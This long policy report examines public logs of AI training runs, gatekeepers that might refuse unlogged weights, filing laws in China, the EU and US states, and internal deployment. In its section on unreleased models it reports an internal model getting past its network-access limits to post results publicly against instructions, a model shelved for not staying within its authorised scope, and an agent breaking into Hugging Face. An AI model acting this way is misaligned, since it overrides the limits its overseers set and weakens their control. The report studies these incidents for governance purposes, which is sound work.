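According to Tinfoil, a customer's device can tell which weights a server has loaded and could refuse any others. Apple's public promise does not include this capability. If a log held attested training records, the device could look up the weights' hash there and refuse a model without a record. This check would be simple to add because Tinfoil's customers already verify the root. But few developers with secret weights have shown that they would accept such a rule, and the models Tinfoil takes from Hugging Face are already public.

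### Loading software and chips

The program that loads downloaded weights could hash the file, look for its record in the log, and refuse to load the weights if there is none. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the 140-gigabyte model would take 70 seconds, and the program could save the result for next time. Modelwrap is a partial precedent for this hypothetical rule. It rejects weights that differ from the expected ones, but it will load a model whose training nobody has recorded.

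Most widely used loading programs are open source, so a user could delete the check and recompile the program, or download a modified copy. The rule would still protect people who wanted it, much as Chrome's rule protects users who don't tamper with Chrome. It would do little to stop an organisation from deliberately running an unlogged model.

Software that refuses to load unlogged weights would also need an exception for models that people train for themselves. A hospital that adapts a model to its own patient records should not have to publish an entry before using it. Browsers make a comparable exception for private certificate authorities, which affects only machines whose administrators have chosen to trust those authorities. A similar setting in loading software would let any developer exempt its own models on its own computers, and these are often the models that a public log would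 most need to cover.

A check in the chip would be harder to remove. In one possible design, the chip's firmware would store the training log's public key. Before running a model, the firmware would hash the weights and verify an inclusion proof, and it would block the model if the proof failed. A large model is spread over many chips, so each chip would need a proof for its own slice of the weights. The firmware would also need a way to identify the weights, because a chip can multiply large tables of numbers without any information about what they represent.

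A chip that accepted only logged weights could not train a model, because each training step changes the weights. Manufacturers would have to sell separate chips for training models and for running them, or add a training mode that skipped the check. Anyone with access to that mode could run an unlogged model while pretending to train it.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, considers a stricter idea, a chip with one model's weights built into its metal. MIRI finds this possible in theory but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because developers change their models often and need to move chips between tasks. Each model would also require its own manufacturing process.

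Software checks backed by hardware attestation are more flexible, but they inherit the hardware's weaknesses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology and praises PCC, but argues that the record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the infrastructure for checking attestations does not work at scale. Support also varies between chips. Google's TPUs did not yet offer this protection on the chip itself, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A rule that depended on attestation would have to exempt such chips or exclude a large part of the industry's hardware.

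### Refusal in software registries

Software developers have faced a related problem for years. Programs depend on packages that other people publish in online registries, and an attacker who replaces a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. Registries have tried optional signatures and mandatory checks.

The programming language Go has the closest equivalent of a browser's rule. When a developer adds a package, the `go` command downloads it, calculates its hash and compares the hash with an entry in a public log, the Go checksum database. It stops if the hashes differ or it cannot obtain an entry. The check has been on by default since 2019, but users can switch it off or exempt private packages. Each log entry links a package name and version to a hash, so, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out, anyone can search the log for a version with two different hashes.

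Publishers of Go packages do not have to do anything to comply. The first time someone requests a new version, the database fetches the package and creates the entry. Because the log's operator does this work, a default check can cover nearly every public package without anyone having to persuade thousands of publishers to participate.

Elsewhere the publisher has to act, and the results depend on whether the registry insists:

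| System | Who supplies the evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | the database's operator | the `go` command stops by default |
| Maven Central, for Java | the publisher signs | the registry rejects the package |
| PyPI, for Python (until 2023) | the publisher could sign | users could install the package anyway |
| Hugging Face commit signing | the publisher can sign | users can download the model anyway |

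Maven Central requires all publishers to sign their packages. PyPI made signatures optional, and few publishers used them. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that a significant share of those signatures could not be verified, and PyPI dropped support for them in 2023. PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry, now accept provenance statements, which describe where and how someone built a package. These are also optional, and the standard installers accept packages without them.

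The pattern fits the history of Certificate Transparency, in which most CAs waited for a penalty before they logged certificates. However, the cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of refusal. Go requires nothing of publishers, while PyPI's old signatures were awkward to make and often useless to the recipient. Maven Central can ensure that every package has a signature by requiring one at upload, but unlike a check on the user's machine, this protects a user only if someone verifies the signature.

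A model hub could copy Go's method for the simplest part of the record by logging the hash of every file itself. Loading programs could then refuse any file whose hash had changed, and every model on the hub would have an entry without any work by its publisher. But the hub could not fill in the training compute, data or ancestor runs, because it did not carry out the training. Go's success is therefore good evidence that a log of published files could be complete, but much weaker evidence that a log of training records could be.

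### How concentrated the gatekeepers are

Certificate Transparency needed only a few browser makers to agree, because Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox account for nearly all web browsing. Some of the possible gatekeepers for AI are similarly concentrated. Hugging Face is the largest hub for open models, three American companies dominate cloud computing, and Nvidia leads the market for AI chips.

Market share overstates their power, because a developer can choose its hub, cloud and chips. Suppose a browser used by 60 per cent of a site's visitors refuses its certificate. The site loses all those visitors unless they change browser. Now suppose a hub that supplies 60 per cent of a model's downloads refuses the model, and the developer posts it elsewhere. If nine out of ten of the hub's users follow, the developer loses only

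0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent of its downloads. The percentages are invented, but a hub would need far more than a browser's market share to have the same effect.

The largest developers also spread their work across several suppliers. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic became the first leading AI company with partnerships across Amazon, Google and Microsoft in November 2025, and it trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement its Nvidia chips. A refusal by one supplier would be expensive and inconvenient for either company, but it would not necessarily keep a model from running. An agreement between all the major suppliers would have more effect, but some of them would have to enforce the rule against themselves. Google, for example, develops Gemini, makes the chips it runs on and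 owns the data centres.

Users' devices are the closest equivalent to browsers. Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, and an AI developer cannot choose its customers' phones. The two companies could require apps that send personal data to a hosted model to obtain an attestation from the server first. App makers would have a strong reason to comply, because if Apple refused them, they would lose every iPhone user who did not switch phones. This check would not cover requests that business customers send to a model from their own servers.

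Such a rule would also depend on hosting companies producing the attestations, which few now do. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70 per cent confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027. Its reason is that these systems protect a developer's weights from theft as well as its customers' data. If that is right, developers may install much of the necessary hardware for their own benefit. A phone maker would then have to persuade them to attest to their weights and training records as well as their software. Apple's public promises for PCC do not yet cover weights or training records.

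## Laws that make release depend on a filing

A developer can switch cloud providers more easily than it can give up the Chinese or European market. A government could therefore enforce an acceptance rule more effectively than any single hub or host. Several governments already require AI developers to file or publish documents around the time of a release, but none of the laws below requires an attested training record.

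| Law | What triggers the duty | What the developer must say about training | What the public sees | If the filing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | a public service that could influence opinion | results of a safety assessment that covers the training data | name, provider and filing number | the service should not launch, and app stores should refuse it |
| EU AI Act | a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | compute, and a summary of the data | the data summary | fines, and possibly restriction of the model |
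| California's SB 53 | release of a model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | nothing | a transparency report | fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | the same, plus registration of large developers | nothing | a transparency report and a list of developers | fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | the same as New York | nothing | the same, plus a redacted audit report | fines |

### China's filing of public services

China comes closest to making release conditional on a filing. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), they require an assessment and a filing for any system that could influence public opinion or mobilise the population. In practice this includes most public chatbots.

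The provider first assesses the safety of its own service and then applies through the local cyberspace office. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* also describes this route. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, completes the filing and publishes the service's name and number. Apps that only call an already filed model go through a lighter procedure called registration, which the local office handles.

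The 2023 rules require providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain any legally required consent for personal information. Officials can ask a provider to explain where its data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it. Under technical guidance from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, providers were to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent of those items had to be free of unacceptable material.

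Such an inspection can reveal a good deal about the dataset the provider presents. However, the guidance did not call for evidence that the provider had trained the model on only that dataset. A provider could assess a clean collection of documents and train on a larger one.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026, including 133 services and 224 apps that were new in September and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so registered apps had more than doubled in ten months. ABC Color warns that these figures do not equal the number of models or companies. They also do not measure the number of training runs.

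An app already on the market must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. Users can look up the number in the public list, but it identifies a service rather than a particular file of weights, so it would look just as valid if the provider switched to different weights. The regulator records changes to filings, but it reported only one in September and October, when the list already had more than 1,100 services, so the list probably does not record every update to a model.

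China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" cover services that generate text, speech, images and virtual characters (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). Article 13 requires app stores to verify an app's safety assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This makes the store a gatekeeper, much like a model hub with an acceptance rule, although the store checks paperwork and never sees the weights.

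It is unclear how reliably the stores refuse unfiled apps. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that in July 2026 the regulator announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The total does not separate unfiled products from those with other faults, but it suggests that many products reached users before anyone intervened. The stores also can't block chatbots that run on ordinary websites.

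### Notification and market access in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties that resemble a training record. The first is the notification described earlier, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives the AI Office a compute figure, but the provider can release the model without waiting for approval. The notification is confidential, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

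The second duty requires providers of general-purpose models of any size to publish what the Commission calls a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content (quoted in Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In the Commission's template, providers list their main sources, including large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but give quantities only in broad ranges. Example Labs, the invented company with 15 trillion training tokens, would tick "more than 10 trillion", the same range as a company with 50 trillion.

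Authors and publishers can use such a summary to judge whether a model may have been trained on their work. It is much less useful for checking the size of a run, and it comes with no evidence that it is accurate. The provider must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public cannot see.

These duties depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes hosted models offered through a programming interface or a chatbot, as well as weights published for download from a hub. Purely internal uses can fall outside the definition.

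The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists loss of access to the EU market as a possible penalty, and that could cost such a company much more.

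The Commission has to investigate before it can restrict a model. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, carry out its own evaluation. It can then ask the provider to correct the problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.) One set concerned safety and security. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

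The duty to publish a summary had applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Missing summaries had evidently not kept these companies' models off the market. Under a rule like Chrome's, a new model without a summary would have been blocked on its first day. The AI Office could at least see which summaries were missing by checking the websites of companies it knew, but it would not have found an unknown provider this way.

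### Publication and registration in three US states

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Example Labs' 70-billion-parameter model used about a sixteenth of that and would be exempt from all three. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

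California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, although important differences remain.

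The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the report to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The list does not include training compute, data, hardware or earlier models.

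These laws require developers to publish a report when they release a model. A developer that releases a model without the report breaks the law, but the model can stay in use while the state pursues a penalty. Officials do not have to approve the report. Large developers in New York and Illinois face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

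Registration requirements in New York and Illinois go further, making a filing a condition of both development and release, at least on paper. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) states that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, contains almost the same sentence. Both provisions begin on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

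The statement describes the company, not its models. It gives the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A developer with a current statement could release five new models before its next renewal without filing again, if none of the reported details changed. Each state will publish a list of developers that have filed. A name on the list suggests that the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, but readers can't tell how many.

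The penalty for failing to file is also small. Either state can charge $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. A full year would cost $365,000, and for a company with revenue of $500 million this is

365,000 ÷ 500,000,000 ≈ 0.0007,

or 0.07 per cent of revenue. A company might still register to avoid a public dispute or other legal trouble. But neither filing section tells cloud hosts or app stores to refuse an unregistered developer's models. The ban on operating without a statement might give a state grounds to seek a court order, though neither section mentions one. A New York spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

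New York is still building the office that will check the filings. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Since then the state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes. A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced models and help review companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may limit the programme.

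Illinois will rely partly on private auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from the California and New York laws, which depend on documents that developers write themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before enactment, starts the annual audits in 2028. It bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and gives them access to unredacted documents. They check whether the developer has followed its safety framework and met its publication duties. An auditor with that access might notice a false statement about training, but the bill does not require anyone to verify a training run.

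New York could ask for more without a new law. The oversight office decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also lets it consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That power seems to cover a rule requiring developers to file the hash of every model they release, although a developer might dispute this in court. Requiring hosts to refuse models without a filed hash would be a much larger step and would probably need legislation.

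### Automatic refusal and official judgment

Chrome checks certificates without involving any official. The filing sections in New York and Illinois contain no cryptographic check. The duties in China, the EU and California also appear to rest on documents and numbers that people read, and to include no proof that software could verify each time someone loads or queries a model. Outside China, developers can normally file or publish their documents and release the model without official approval, though officials may step in later.

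The main advantage of official judgment is that a filing can be false, and an official, unlike software, can investigate it. Officials can also act on a model whose paperwork is in order. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Looking up those models in a training log would not have prevented the attack. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

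People can also consider the damage a refusal would do. When one log used the wrong signing key in 2023, browsers rejected more than 150,000 certificates that CAs had properly logged. A similar fault in a training log could cut hospitals or banks off from a model they depend on, with nobody able to make a quick exception. An official could give a developer a week to correct a clerical error and still act at once against a dangerous model. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office planned to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which makes sense if most failures are honest mistakes.

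Dialogue takes time, however, and a developer can keep selling its model in the meantime. Developers that expect a warning first have a reason to wait, like the CAs that put off logging until Chrome's deadline. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

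Discretion also exposes regulators to political pressure in every case. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". An official deciding whether to block a leading American model would expect the same. With an automatic rule, the main political fight would come when the government adopted it, and officials would not have to single out a company each time. They could still face pressure to grant exemptions or suspend the rule.

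Enforcement also depends on staffing. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office for the start of enforcement, and they have to deal with companies from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Software could look up every model on a hub each day at little cost, but it would do less well if the rule required a judgment, such as whether a summary of training data was detailed enough.

Software can check that a required entry exists and matches a particular file, leaving officials to investigate whether the entry is true, which they are better placed to do. China already divides the work roughly this way: app stores are supposed to reject apps without a filing, and officials deal with the contents. The weakness of China's system is that a filing number can stay the same when the model's weights change. The EU could require hubs and hosts to refuse any new model whose hash did not appear in a published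 training summary, which would give the AI Office more time to investigate summaries that looked false. This would probably require an amendment, because the current law places the duty to publish on the provider.

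## Internal use and private deployment

Chrome's logging rule has exceptions for organisations that use certificates only internally. These exceptions do little harm on the web, because nobody outside the organisation accepts those certificates. A similar exception for AI could leave some of the most capable models out of the log, since a developer can use a model internally without anyone else's acceptance.

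### Certificates for a company's own machines

A company can run its own CA for its intranet. Chrome trusts that CA only on machines where an administrator has installed its root certificate. Google's root policy doesn't apply to the CA, and Chrome doesn't require receipts for its certificates. The company couldn't log them anyway, because public logs reject certificates from locally trusted CAs, according to Google's Chromium documentation.

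Administrators can also switch off the check for certificates from public CAs. One Chrome setting exempts listed websites and another exempts certificates issued to a particular organisation. Microsoft Edge also has the first kind of setting. *Disable Certificate Transparency enforcement for specific URLs* warns that using it makes wrongly issued certificates for those sites harder to detect.

At first, Google was willing to exempt only listed websites from Chrome's CT requirement. In *CT Enforcement logic on Chrome*, Bowen (2017) asked for a way to exempt a CA by its key, and Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, replied that Google had left this out on purpose. Bowen objected that trying to restrict administrators was futile because they could patch Chrome. Google later added an exemption of this kind.

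The US government needed these settings as soon as the general rule took effect in July 2018. Its CA issued certificates for agencies' intranet sites, but some operating systems also trusted that CA by default, so Chrome treated it as public and blocked new certificates without receipts. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a federal guide, told agencies to turn off enforcement for the affected sites. It advised them to list specific agency domains, but one of its sample settings exempted everything under .gov and .mil. With that setting, Chrome would have accepted an unlogged certificate for any .gov or .mil website, including a fraudulent certificate from a hacked public CA.

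Even a careless exemption like this affects only the machines that the organisation manages. A citizen's phone would still reject the false certificate. To exploit the settings more widely, an attacker would need administrator control over each victim's device, and could then read the victim's traffic in easier ways.

### Use without acceptance

A bank buys a certificate to prove its identity to visitors' browsers, so the certificate loses almost all its value if Chrome refuses it. Model weights, however, are useful to whoever holds them. If every hub and host refused Example Labs' model, the company could still use it internally and would lose only what it could have earned from release.

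Suppose release would bring in revenue R. Complying with the acceptance rule costs C, which includes the value of any secrets the record gives away. Release may also cost the developer D, for instance by helping its rivals. The developer will log and release the model if

R − C − D > 0.

The value of internal use, V, does not appear in this condition because the developer gets it either way. V is close to zero for a public website's certificate, but for a model it could be larger than R.

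With invented figures of $2 billion for V, $1.5 billion for R, $0.1 billion for C and $0.5 billion for D, release earns the developer a net $0.9 billion, so the developer releases the model and logs it. If D rises to $1.5 billion because rivals could use the model to speed up their own research, release would lose $0.1 billion, so the developer keeps the model to itself and still has the $2 billion. Raising C to $1.1 billion while D stays at $0.5 billion has the same effect. Requiring a very demanding record could therefore make the log less complete, because some developers would choose not to release their models.

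The main objection is that training a large model is expensive and most developers need customers to pay for it. If so, most large models would reach a gatekeeper eventually. The known periods of internal use before launch give this some support. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. They think these periods have since become shorter, though the exact length is often unknown. But this evidence comes only from models that reached customers, so it can't show how many never do.

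Developers may also keep more of their models internal. Delaney and colleagues suggest that they may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. The gains may already be large. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that its staff were on average four times as productive with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is self-reported and research productivity is hard to measure, but even a much smaller gain would be worth keeping from competitors.

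A developer that needs revenue can still keep its best model for its own research and sell last year's model, or a smaller one trained on the best model's outputs. The need for revenue is therefore a reason to expect most developers to have some entries in the log, but a much weaker reason to expect an entry for every large run.

### Unreleased models in 2026

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on internal use, predicted that the companies developing the most advanced systems would be the first to use them. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI's work in mathematics. In 2025 it tested a model on olympiad problems. It called the model a research project and planned no release in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems,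 which it described in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). By May an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

The largest example came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing on the scale of its ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

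OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Mathematicians will need time to judge how much of this work is correct and new, but the timing matters more for a log. If the claim is accurate, the model was doing valuable work very early in its development. OpenAI said in October that it was working towards a release but gave no date.

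Internal use can also affect outsiders. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff limited access to the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, which could work for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions that stopped earlier models. In one test it was told to post results only to an internal channel, but it got past the limits on its network access and published them on a public code site. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

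Other people in a public contest to speed up training saw the method and used it before OpenAI took the posting down. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest, did too. The unreleased model had therefore affected work outside OpenAI. Because its weights stayed inside the company, no model hub or hosting service had the chance to refuse to host them.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Many people would consider that responsible, but a log that required entries only at release would have no record of a model that its own developer considered too risky to sell.

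Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. The figures are evidence that internal use is valuable and growing quickly, but they don't separate released versions of Claude from unreleased ones, so they don't show how much internal use a log would miss.

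The table sets out what would have happened if hubs and hosts had applied an acceptance rule in 2026.

| Model | Known use before or without general release | Status in October 2026 | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | development and testing at OpenAI | released in September | yes, at release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | six weeks inside Anthropic | supplied to selected partners from April | only if a host or partner required it |
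| OpenAI's long-horizon model | research, with access paused and then restored | limited internal access when last described, in July | none |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 722 manuscripts | release intended, no date | none |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | internal tests | release shelved | none |

OpenAI doesn't always name the models in its announcements, so two of these rows could describe versions of the same model. Outsiders know about all five cases only because the companies or the press chose to report them.

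### Late entries and missing entries

If a log recorded models only on release, it would have listed GPT-6 Astra late. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described Astra as an upcoming model that might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had released it by 8 September 2026, when Axios published *AI is changing math*. The log would never list a model that is never released. Until Astra's release, a reader of the log couldn't have distinguished it from such a model, because neither would have appeared.

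The two kinds of gap grow differently. If developers release λ models a year, each after an average delay of d years, then about

λ × d

finished models are waiting for their entries at any time. In the earlier example, developers carried out ten large runs in a year and released six of the models. With a delay of six weeks, the log would be missing 6 × 6/52 ≈ 0.7 of those six on average. With a delay of six months it would be missing three, but the number would stay at about three from year to year. The four models that never come out add up. After three years at the same rate, 12 runs would be permanently absent.

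A late log entry is nearly as useful as a prompt one for reconstructing the history of AI, but much less useful as a warning, because the models not yet logged are the newest and usually the most capable. A six-month delay would also let a developer use a model to help build its successor before outsiders learned that the first model existed.

Logging a training run late can also weaken the evidence in the record. Hardware has to produce attestations during training, and an inspector can re-run segments only if the developer kept its checkpoints. A developer that trained a model for internal use and decided months later to sell it might have neither attestations nor checkpoints, and could then offer little evidence beyond its signature.

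The released file may also differ from the one the developer used internally. OpenAI trained its long-horizon model further after the incidents, which changed the weights and therefore their hash. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers can adjust internal models continuously and split them into several variants, some without the safeguards of the public version. An entry made at release would normally describe only one of these files.

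Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. If OpenAI later releases a model, mathematicians will want to know whether it is the same one used for the results in OpenAI's manuscripts. They could check a downloaded file against a hash of the weights, but only if OpenAI had published the hash with the manuscripts instead of waiting until release.

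### Selected customers and governments

Anthropic started using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

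This kind of private deployment differs from internal use because someone outside the developer has to accept the model. A partner could refuse to run its source code through Mythos Preview without an attested training record. If it used the model through Anthropic's servers, it would also need an attestation that those servers were running the recorded weights. In practice, the partner would have little bargaining power. Anthropic chooses the partners, and one that refused to take part without a record would lose early warning of flaws in its products while its competitors received theirs.

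A government has more leverage as a customer because it can require the record by contract, send inspectors and take its business elsewhere. A defence ministry also has an interest in how a supplier trained a model, since a hidden backdoor could put its operations at risk. But it may not want the public to know which models it has bought or what they can do. It could ask for the evidence in confidence or keep its own closed log, much as a company runs its own certificate authority. That log could cover every model the ministry accepts without adding any entries to the public log.

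The ministry could instead publish only a commitment to each record, using the random-number method described earlier. Outsiders could then count the entries, and a court or parliamentary committee could later check that nobody had rewritten the records. Some governments would consider even the count too revealing. Legislators have usually accepted such secrecy. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

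### How the law treats internal use

California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly but does not require a public entry for it. Kwon and Casper explain that the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer does not have to produce a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Giving selected partners access to a model would appear to count as deployment.

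Large developers must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state confidential summaries of these risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state may therefore learn of dangers from a model that the public has never heard of. However, the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking them. The law also requires a review before a developer uses a model "extensively internally" but doesn't define "extensively". New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions.

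The position in the EU is less certain. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act would cover most operational internal models, even though its duties depend on placing a model on the market. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, under which a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a provider's own use.

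But the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's meeting notes would probably qualify, but one that writes the training code for the next commercial release arguably would not, because the product depends on it. Nobody appears to have tested this in court.

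Even for models within the Act's scope, the AI Office receives a detailed report only when the provider places the model on the market. This timing comes from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that providers can sign to show compliance. For a model used only inside the company, the Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety processes. The detailed report is confidential, but it has to explain how the provider has used the model, including to develop other models, so it could reveal months of earlier internal use to the Office.

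China's filing system does not cover internal use. Article 2 of the 2023 interim rules exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use a large model for its own research for years without filing it under these rules, though it would still have to follow China's other data and security laws.

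A regulator with strong powers may still not know where to use them. Kwon and Casper give the example of the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the US government ask developers for code, training data and weights. Officials would first have to know which companies had covered models, and they lack that information when a company uses a model only internally.

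### Proposals for governing internal deployment

Most proposals would require developers to report when they start using a model, even if they never sell it. Delaney and colleagues want a risk report each time a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In it, the company would assess whether the means, motive and opportunity for harm existed, both for misbehaviour by the model and for misuse by staff. Details about dishonest insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them could help those insiders.

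Charnock and colleagues list facts that would fit more easily into a log. A developer would disclose whether an internal model was a fine-tuned or smaller version of a public one, what share of internal computing it used, and how long it ran without human direction. Regulators and auditors could receive sensitive details first, and the public could receive a summary after a short delay. The proposal covers any model that does important work on AI research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Disclosing the public version of a model would therefore not count as disclosing a special internal version.

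Someone must still decide when experimentation ends and use begins. Kwon and Casper suggest that the duty could depend on what the model does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive systems. Another option is a limit on the total compute spent running the model. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to a 70-billion-parameter model after

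10²³ ÷ (2 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or about 700 billion. This limit is invented, but any such number would be easier to check than a word like "extensively". It would also be a rough guide to danger, because a model can do harm in far fewer tokens. And a developer could stay below the limit by counting each variant as a new model.

These proposals depend on the developer reporting truthfully, though outsiders can test some of its claims if it gives them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. This was a useful check on the models and systems Anthropic had chosen to show him, but he was not looking for models it had not mentioned.

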